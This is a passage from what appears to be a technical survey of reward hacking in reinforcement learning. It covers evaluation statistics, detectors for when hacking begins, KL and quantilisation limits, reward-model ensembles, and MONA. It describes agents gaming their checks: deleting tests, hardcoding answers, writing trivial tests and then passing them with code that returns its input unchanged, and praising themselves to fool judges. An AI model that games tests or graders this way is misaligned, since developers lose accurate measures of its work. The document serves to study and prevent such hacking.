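The formula assumes that tasks are independent, which is often false. Ten faults from one repository give the designer less information than ten faults from ten repositories. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that reported standard errors in typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error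 is twice the reported one, the designer needs four times as many tasks. The designer can easily check for this problem with a null test, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, by comparing two samples from a single model. If the analysis finds significant differences between them more often than it should, its error bars are too narrow.

Comparisons between average scores reveal little about rare failures. Suppose reviewers check n attempts and find none in which the agent deleted a test. If the agent deletes tests with probability p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

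upper bound on p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers find no deleted tests in n attempts, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the agent deletes tests in less than about 3/n of attempts. This bound, known as the rule of three, is 1% after 300 clean attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. At a rate just under 1%, an agent that does 100,000 tasks a month could still delete tests in nearly 1,000 of them. The rule assumes that reviewers catch every case. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

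### Combining expensive and cheap verdicts

Experts may have time to judge only a few hundred attempts, while a language model can judge thousands. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use both. The cheap judge scores a large set of attempts. Experts and the cheap judge both score a small random set, where the average difference between their verdicts estimates the cheap judge's bias. The designer then subtracts this bias:

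estimate = cheap average on the large set − (cheap average − expert average) on the small set.

Suppose the cheap judge accepts 70% of 2,000 attempts. On another 200, it accepts 71% and the experts accept 61%, so its estimated bias is 10 points and the corrected estimate is 60%. The uncertainty has two parts:

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of (cheap − expert)/200 + variance of cheap/2,000).

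If the judge and the experts disagree on 14% of the small set, the margin is 5.4 points. With the 200 expert verdicts alone, it would be 6.8 points, so adding the judge's verdicts narrows the margin as much as about 115 more expert verdicts would.

The saving is useful but modest, and it depends on how good the cheap judge is. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 30% of attempts, the margin would be 7.7 points, worse than ignoring the cheap judge. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the cheap judge's verdicts, so that a poor judge counts for little.

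The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the model judge makes, provided the small set of attempts that experts judge is a random sample. The correction therefore cannot include attempts that experts reviewed because the model judges disagreed about them. To compare two agents, the designer can have experts judge both agents' attempts at a random sample of tasks, then apply the same method to the difference between the agents' scores on each task.

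Measuring the judge's error rates on one agent and using them to correct both agents' scores saves labels, but it can make the comparison less accurate than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was truly 4.8 points better, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and did better with Qwen's. A version of *PPI++* with separate expert labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

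This mistake is likely when comparing ordinary and robust training. If the cheap judge shares weaknesses with the training grader, it will overrate the ordinary agent more than the robust one. The designer should therefore have experts label a sample from each agent, and should not trust the comparison if the judge's accuracy is near chance for either one.

### Finding when the gap opens

To find when hacking began, the designer can also run both graders on checkpoints saved during training and plot the two scores. The tasks used for this should be separate from those in the sealed evaluation, since the designer will probably use the plot to decide when to stop training. With 300 tasks and a 10-point gap made up entirely of bad passes, the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points, so a two-point rise at a single checkpoint could easily be chance.

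Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL in which the start of hacking is known fairly precisely. A language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, and this is the clean score. A second judge looks for one particular feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it is present:

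training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The features were specific words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. They counted hacking as starting at the first step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. Because any one choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common starting step.

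Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The model was quickest to exploit features that already tended to appear in good answers early in training. Hacking began at step 68 with blessings on health questions, which were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Self-praise was much rarer in good answers, and hacking with it began at step 460 on health questions and step 478 on instructions. This makes sense because training on the clean part of the reward also reinforces whatever good answers happen to contain. The pattern is tentative with only six runs, but it suggests that a training run with no gap after 100 steps may still develop one later.

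These runs can also be compared on benchmarks that were not used in training. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7. It reached 33.3 after training on the clean score, but only 23.7 to 27.3 after training that led to hacking. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 and the one trained on the clean score 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the judge model is biased toward the hacked answers. A designer who used only Arena-Hard as a held-out evaluation would have picked the hacked model.

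Most training runs have no clean score for every answer, so Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs to estimate when hacking began. The agent does not see the clean score and is not told what the feature is. Its best version came within 16 steps of the start of hacking in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, each missed hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this test does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run.

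*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) looks for hacking by altering the agent's answers and scoring them again. Some alterations change only the format, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and others change only the content. If the score depends mostly on the format, the test flags the answer. For agents in games and simulated robots, the equivalent is to alter details they might be exploiting, such as the simulation's physics, and see whether the reward disappears.

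Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that were hacks) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of hacks that the test caught) on 1,200 answers that people had labelled. But these figures are for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, and the simple averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%. In training runs with ten checkpoints each, the warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality, which would often leave time to intervene.

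For reinforcement learning in games and simulations, Shihab, Akter and Sharma report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labelled episodes. These figures are weaker evidence for the method than they appear, because an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), gave the same two figures for a set of six detectors, some of which need the true reward as an input. They also chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on those same episodes, which may make the results somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

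Precision also depends on how common hacking is. About 17% of the labelled answers were hacks, and the stress test wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others. If only 2% of answers were hacks, the test would catch about 16 in every 1,000 answers and raise about 61 false alarms, so only one flag in five would be right. This affects the comparison between training methods, because a successful robust method makes hacks rare. Suppose an ordinary agent hacks in 28% of attempts and a robust one in 2%. A detector with these error rates would flag about 26% of the ordinary agent's attempts and 8% of the robust agent's, so the measured reduction would be 19 points instead of 26. People therefore need to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged attempts from each agent before the designer uses such counts to explain a gap.

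## Limiting how hard the agent is optimised against the reward

Measured and true performance often rise together for a while during training and then diverge. The simplest robust methods keep the flawed reward but stop the policy short of maximising it, on the assumption that training finds real improvements before it finds hacks. The designer then gives up only reward that had stopped bringing true performance, unless the assumption is wrong, in which case the designer loses real improvements and may keep the hacks.

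### Ways to stop short

A limit needs some measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started, and the usual one is KL divergence. For a single prompt,

KL = average of log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy),

where the average runs over the trained policy's own responses and log is the natural logarithm. If the trained policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave once in 100 attempts, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

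Under a KL budget, training maximises the reward while keeping the divergence at or below a fixed limit K. A KL penalty instead makes the training objective the average reward minus w × KL, where the designer chooses the weight w. Developers often adjust w during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty work much like a budget. Early stopping ends the run at a chosen point.

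Best-of-n sampling optimises against the reward without training the policy. The starting policy writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a larger n means harder optimisation.

### How true performance rises and falls

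Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens when the designer keeps optimising against the reward. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as true performance. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

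In each case the gold reward rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the results well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy was

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how quickly the gain grows and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, which is weak evidence on its own. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

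The best-of-n curve is easy to work through. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here and corresponds to 148 responses. The best of 22,000 responses is about as good as the best of six, although its proxy score is much higher. The curve is flat near its peak, so a designer who stops at 25 responses instead of 148 loses only 6% of the gain and generates about a sixth as many responses.

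Stopping too early loses less true reward than stopping too late by the same factor, whatever the values of α and β. At a quarter of the KL divergence where true reward peaks, the gain is 75% of its peak for best-of-n and 85% for reinforcement learning. At four times that divergence, the gain is zero for best-of-n and 61% of its peak for reinforcement learning. A designer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore guess low, at least when the curve is this smooth.

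Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, but with a wider gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

Larger proxies and more labels both delayed or softened the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost as large. Two policy sizes provide little evidence about much more capable systems (see "Whether the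 trade-off grows with capability").

A KL budget that suits one optimisation method does not suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a designer who found the peak at 4 nats with best-of-n and applied that limit to reinforcement learning would stop much too soon.

These results are four years old, and the gold reward was itself a model, so the set-up leaves out the mistakes that human labels contain. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

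### How large a budget the data can support

A proxy that learned from more human comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

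K is the KL budget, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The model assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed.

Both terms in the minimum follow from the fact that the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log n) above the average. A budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses, which gives σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. The data contain no information about any other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, however large the budget.

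Extra data therefore raise the ceiling very slowly. With p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the data-limited bound from 4.17σ to 4.69σ, or about 12%. The budget at which the two limits meet rises from 8.7 to 11.0 nats. If the designer keeps the budget at 4 nats, the ceiling is 2.83σ with either number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the budget K in step with log(pM), which adds about 2.3 nats each time the number of comparisons, M, grows tenfold. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The advice is less useful for choosing the initial budget, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody knows for a real data set. However, overestimating p tenfold makes the budget only 2.3 nats too large.

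They tested how the gain depends on M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

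The returns to data diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain, because log M explained 99.0% of the variation and its fit did not differ significantly from that of √(log M). With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels loosened the fits slightly, and log M then fit marginally better for the smallest proxy.

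Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a mathematical idealisation of KL-penalised training, but trained no policies against the proxies. They leave such training, and human preferences, to future work. Their theory also covers only the best gain a policy can achieve, not how far true reward will fall if the designer exceeds the recommended budget. They prove that well-chosen comparisons, with a suitable starting policy and proxy, can bring the gain within a constant factor of its upper limit.

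### Stopping rules and penalties with guarantees

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that guarantees true reward will not fall. The rule is based on the geometric picture behind Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. The designer must supply one number, the largest possible angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

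Training at first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too. Sooner or later the policy reaches the edge of the region of possible policies and has to slide along it, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward points a further θ away on the other side, and it begins to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as cos φ falling below sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's current rate of improvement as a fraction of its steepest possible rate, the designer can calculate it without knowing the true reward. The rule is to stop when

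(gain in proxy reward / distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible rate).

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy reward is climbing at less than half its steepest rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with many randomly generated pairs of rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of cases there was no decline to prevent, so any reward lost there brought no benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

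The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. Setting it too high only makes training stop too soon, but setting it too low can be as bad as unlimited optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement. This would be hard for a coding agent because θ depends on how the rewards differ across every kind of behaviour, including hacks that nobody has seen.

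*Correlated Proxies* starts from something easier to measure, the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the starting model or typical human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the average, over what the trained policy does, of

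(trained policy's frequency / base policy's frequency) − 1.

Suppose χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.8, true reward must have risen by at least 0.38 standard deviations, but if it is 0.5, the guaranteed gain is only 0.07. The designer can calculate this bound for any trained policy, and if it is above zero, the policy is better than the base policy. The theorem also gives a training objective to maximise, the proxy reward minus λ√χ². The recommended penalty strength is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is now the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, so the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is lower.

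This χ² penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. It grows with the frequency ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so it puts a much heavier penalty on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. It also compares how often the policies reach each situation, not only what they do there, which matters in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step and stay close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose still drifted far outside the healthy range.

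The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. "KL on actions" is the usual penalty.

| Environment | No limit | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
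| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unlimited optimisation did much worse than the base policy in every environment, so any of these limits improved true performance. In traffic and glucose control, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, presumably because good policies there look very different from the base policy.

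These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and only someone who could see the true reward could identify it. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty on situations and actions worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty, so guessing the strength wrong does less harm.

### Sampling from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit called quantilisation in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it, the designer chooses a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top few per cent. An agent that samples from the top 1% should do better than the human on average, but it does not search for the highest-scoring action, which is the most likely to exploit a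 flaw in the reward.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee formally. If the agent samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by reward, it chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as it would by sampling from the whole distribution. For example, if 1 in 10,000 actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous, sampling from the top 1% raises the chance of disaster to at most 1 in 100, which happens when all the disastrous actions rank in that 1%. The bound holds even if the disastrous actions receive the highest rewards, and the designer does not need to know which actions they are.

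A KL budget gives much weaker protection. Sampling from the top 1% moves the policy log 100 = 4.6 nats from the base distribution. But a policy that may move 4.6 nats in any way it likes can choose disastrous actions with any probability P that satisfies

P log(P/0.0001) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/0.9999) ≤ 4.6,

which allows P to reach about 57%. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can spend its whole allowance on one kind of action. Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect, because no response can become more than n times as likely as before. The best of 100 responses therefore has the same worst case as sampling from the top 1%.

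Carey shows that quantilisation gives the best worst-case performance only when the reward may overrate actions but cannot underrate them by more than a known amount. Without such a limit, either imitating the base distribution or maximising the reward has a better guarantee. He also tried quantilisation in three simple games with a flawed reward, and it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three. It clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the walking task, when it imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. It did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

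Long tasks are a bigger problem for agents. If an agent samples from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, which makes the bound worthless. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. The designer can apply the rule to whole plans instead, but sampling enough plans to find the best 1% is much harder. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step tasks and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

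The base distribution matters as much as the fraction. If the starting model already looks up published fixes in a tenth of its attempts, and those attempts score highest, they will make up the entire top 10%.

### Pessimism over several reward models

Pessimism restrains the policy only where the reward seems unreliable, whereas distance limits restrain it in the same way everywhere. The designer trains several reward models, called an ensemble, for instance from different random starting points, and gives each response the lowest score that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give an ordinary good answer scores of 7, 6 and 7, and a strange answer scores of 10, 2 and 3. The ordinary answer leads by less than 2 points if the designer averages the scores, and by 4 if the designer takes the lowest.

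In early experiments with artificially generated labels, Coste and others found that ensembles effectively reduced overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a more mixed conclusion using preferences from human annotators. It compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining (the first stage, in which a language model learns from general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. It also found that ensembles did not prevent several real reward hacks it examined, which is why its full title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

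Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If the human labels slightly favour long answers, every member learns to favour them, and a padded answer might score 9, 8 and 9. Its minimum score is 8, so it beats the honest answer. *Helping or Herding?* similarly argues that methods that calculate the worst case mathematically account for the limited number of preference pairs but not for what the models learned in pretraining.

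Later work found the same weakness when the judges were full language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated each solution to a set of school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but with long enough training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had happened with one judge. The model being trained had apparently found ways to get high scores from all the judges at once.

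Pessimism also lowers performance, because reward models disagree about unfamiliar good answers as well as about hacks, so an ensemble marks down original solutions too. Pessimism is still worthwhile if the designer can use reward models that differ in more than their random starting points. Agreement within the ensemble should not count as evidence that the reward is sound.

### Distance from the starting policy and danger

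The main objection to KL budgets and penalties is that they measure how far a policy has moved from the original, rather than how harmful the change is. A policy can move a long way harmlessly, for example by adopting a new tone, and a small change to a critical behaviour can be disastrous. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Hacks may also be close to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy hacks in 1.2% of its attempts, the share of hacks in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data. A policy that always hacks is then log(1/0.012) = 4.4 nats away. A policy that always uses an excellent honest technique is just as far away if the starting policy uses that technique in 1.2% of its attempts. A KL limit therefore restricts both equally, and if the hack passes the tests more often, training will produce the policy that hacks.

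*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards have heavy tails, a policy can greatly raise its average reward while staying very close to the starting policy in KL divergence. Heavy tails mean that the probability of a high score falls only slowly as the score rises. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the starting policy is 1/t², so that a score above a million has a chance of one in a trillion. A policy that instead reaches such scores once in 100,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least 10. The divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, because the policy almost never does anything different. If those scores are errors in the reward, true performance has not improved, and no realistic KL budget would have prevented this.

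With light tails, raising the average reward by occasionally producing extremely high-scoring outputs requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the average by 10 this way takes about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty leads to real improvement when the errors have light tails and are independent of true reward. They also tested two open reward models. One model's scores looked light-tailed on random text, while the other's looked light-tailed on text written by a language model but were ambiguous on random text. When they searched for inputs that the second model would score extremely highly, the one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice, and they think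 future rewards could have heavier tails.

This failure can't happen when the reward has a maximum value. The coding agent can earn at most 1 per attempt, so no rare attempt can earn a million. But it can still learn a common hack with little optimisation.

The starting policy itself may be a problem for more capable agents. Language models start out as predictors of text, and a good predictor assigns some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL limit relative to such a predictor becomes unreliable for an advanced agent. Current systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but based on an experiment with a language model, they think it could matter in practice. They propose a different rule for staying close to a trusted policy, which is so far only theoretical.

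Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimise less strongly when they act would greatly reduce their performance, because it weakens good planning as well as bad, and that the safety gained would probably not justify the loss. This objection is strongest where the reward is mostly sound. Where ordinary training continues well past the peak in true performance, as it did in all five environments in *Correlated Proxies*, even a crude limit improves true performance.

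### Finding the right strength when hacks are invisible

Each of these methods has a setting that the designer must choose, and the reward cannot guide the choice because a weaker limit nearly always gives a higher reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger for quantilisation. As the designer samples from a smaller and smaller top fraction, performance seems to improve while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilisation to reinforcement learning, leaves open how an agent could find a suitable threshold by itself.

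The formulas offer a partial answer by replacing a setting the designer can only guess with a quantity they can try to estimate. The correlation r is the most practical of these quantities because it depends only on the base policy's behaviour. The designer can have experts score a random sample of that behaviour, compare their scores with the reward, and calculate λ before training begins, when the agent has not yet learned any new hacks. Labelling is harder for long tasks because it requires true scores for individual steps as well as final results.

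It is better to have the held-out judge score agents trained under limits of several strengths, or checkpoints from a single run. The results for *Correlated Proxies* and the peaks that Aouad and colleagues report both depended on access to the true reward in this way. As with any choice of checkpoint, the tasks used for this must be separate from those in the final evaluation. If several strengths score about the same, the strictest is the sensible choice because it gives up little measured performance and leaves less room for hacks that the judge missed.

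This works only for hacks that the held-out judge can detect. If a hack fools the judge too, both curves keep rising and the designer sees no reason to stop. If the agent learns a hack before it learns to do good work, no strength is right, because any limit loose enough to allow the good work also allows the hack. The designer then needs a limit that restricts the hack more than the good work. One candidate is to shorten the horizon over which training reinforces actions, which is meant to block hacks that take several steps to set up while still letting the agent optimise each step fully.

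## Shortening the horizon over which the agent is optimised

Some reward hacks take a single action, such as submitting code with the test answers hardcoded. Others need preparation. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can first write very easy ones and later submit bad code that passes them. The easy tests bring no extra reward by themselves, and the bad code would fail proper tests, so the agent gains only if it does both. Farquhar and colleagues call these single-step and multi-step reward hacking. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps to get the high return. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it may be one reply in a conversation or one command.

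Ordinary reinforcement learning finds multi-step hacks because it credits earlier actions with later rewards. If an agent writes easy tests and then bad code that passes them, training makes it more likely to write easy tests again. Crediting each action only with its immediate reward would prevent this, but the agent would not learn to prepare usefully for later steps either. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which keeps the short horizon but also rewards each action according to an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be.

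### How MONA scores an action

Each action receives two rewards. The instantaneous reward r^I is whatever the action earns immediately. The approval reward r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Training then reinforces an action according to

ordinary RL: reward now + all later rewards in the episode

MONA: r^I + r^A.

The designer can cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training algorithm as if every step were a complete episode.

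Suppose the coding agent first writes tests, which an overseer scores, and then writes code, whose reward is the share of those tests that it passes. These numbers are invented:

| | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Under ordinary training, which compares the totals, the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests, 0.9 for thorough ones and 0.7 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. It separately learns to write the best code it can for whatever tests it has. The overseer only has to rate easy tests slightly lower than thorough ones, without needing to realise that easy tests are the first half of a hack. If both kinds of test scored 0.8, MONA would favour neither, and the agent would probably keep whatever habit it started with.

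Both methods use the same rewards in this example, so grading every step is not enough by itself. Ordinary training still reinforces an action that gets a slightly lower grade now if it leads to a larger reward later.

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents had a similar aim, which Farquhar and colleagues turned into a formal objective that they could test. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and others proposed in 2020, also uses a signal other than the agent's own later reward to steer its influence on the future, but it relies on stronger assumptions. David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, pointed out in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences is already close to MONA because it optimises one response at a time. The difference between that training and MONA matters for agents that take many steps before anyone grades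 the result.

### What the theorems guarantee

The safety argument uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training credits to the action. Under ordinary training, there is a chain

action → current state → next state → … → later state → later reward,

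so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA credits the action only with r^I and r^A from the same step, so every chain ends there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, its instantaneous reward and its approval, but nothing later.

Training therefore never rewards an agent for weakening a test that it will face ten steps later. Training can still reward the agent for making its current action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. Habits from earlier training could still lead a language model to carry out a multi-step hack that MONA never reinforced.

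Two further theorems concern performance. The value of a state under a policy is the total instantaneous reward the policy would collect on average from that state onward. If the approval for an action equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the whole episode. This is because the best action at any step maximises the reward now plus what an optimal agent could collect afterwards, and r^I + r^A equals that sum. The short horizon therefore does not reduce performance by itself, and any loss comes from imperfect approval.

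However, "optimal" here means optimal under the reward as the designer wrote it. If a hack increases that reward, the optimal policy uses it, and approval calculated this way will reward steps that prepare for it. MONA is then the same as ordinary RL, as Filan points out. A designer who distrusts the reward needs approval that excludes reward gained by hacking.

The other theorem assumes that the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy. The MONA agent then collects at least as much reward as the expert from every state, because at each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Suppose an expert programmer's usual next move leads to an average return of 0.6, but a different move would let the same programmer average 0.8. An agent that imitates the programmer gets 0.6, whereas a MONA agent chooses the better move. This guarantee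 assumes exact approval and perfect optimisation, and it too concerns only the reward.

How far an agent can surpass its overseer depends on how much easier it is to judge a good action than to think of one. Lindner is optimistic because he often recognises good research proposals that he would not have come up with himself. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that even AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was beyond what an agent trained this way could learn. Lee thought hard about the move, so a top player acting as overseer might have rated it highly, though a strong amateur would not. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Because the reward in Go is sound, this would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA when there is no reward hacking to prevent.

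### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two language-model tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on a small simulated grid. In the language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary RL used identical rewards and differed only in whether training passed the final reward back to the first step.

The test-driven development task represents work that is hard to check, where the designer relies on the agent to help define success. The agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it is not instructed to assess how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that pass, minus a penalty for length. The researchers measured true performance with ten to twenty reliable tests per problem, which they kept out of training. They trained ten agents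 with each method.

The MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents on the reward but higher on the held-out tests, which measured true performance. The difference appeared gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better code, but the ordinary agents' tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, an ordinary agent tested only single words, while a MONA agent also tested sentences. After about 500 steps, a MONA agent that had to sort a list called Python's sorting function, while an ordinary agent submitted a program that returned its input unchanged and wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order.

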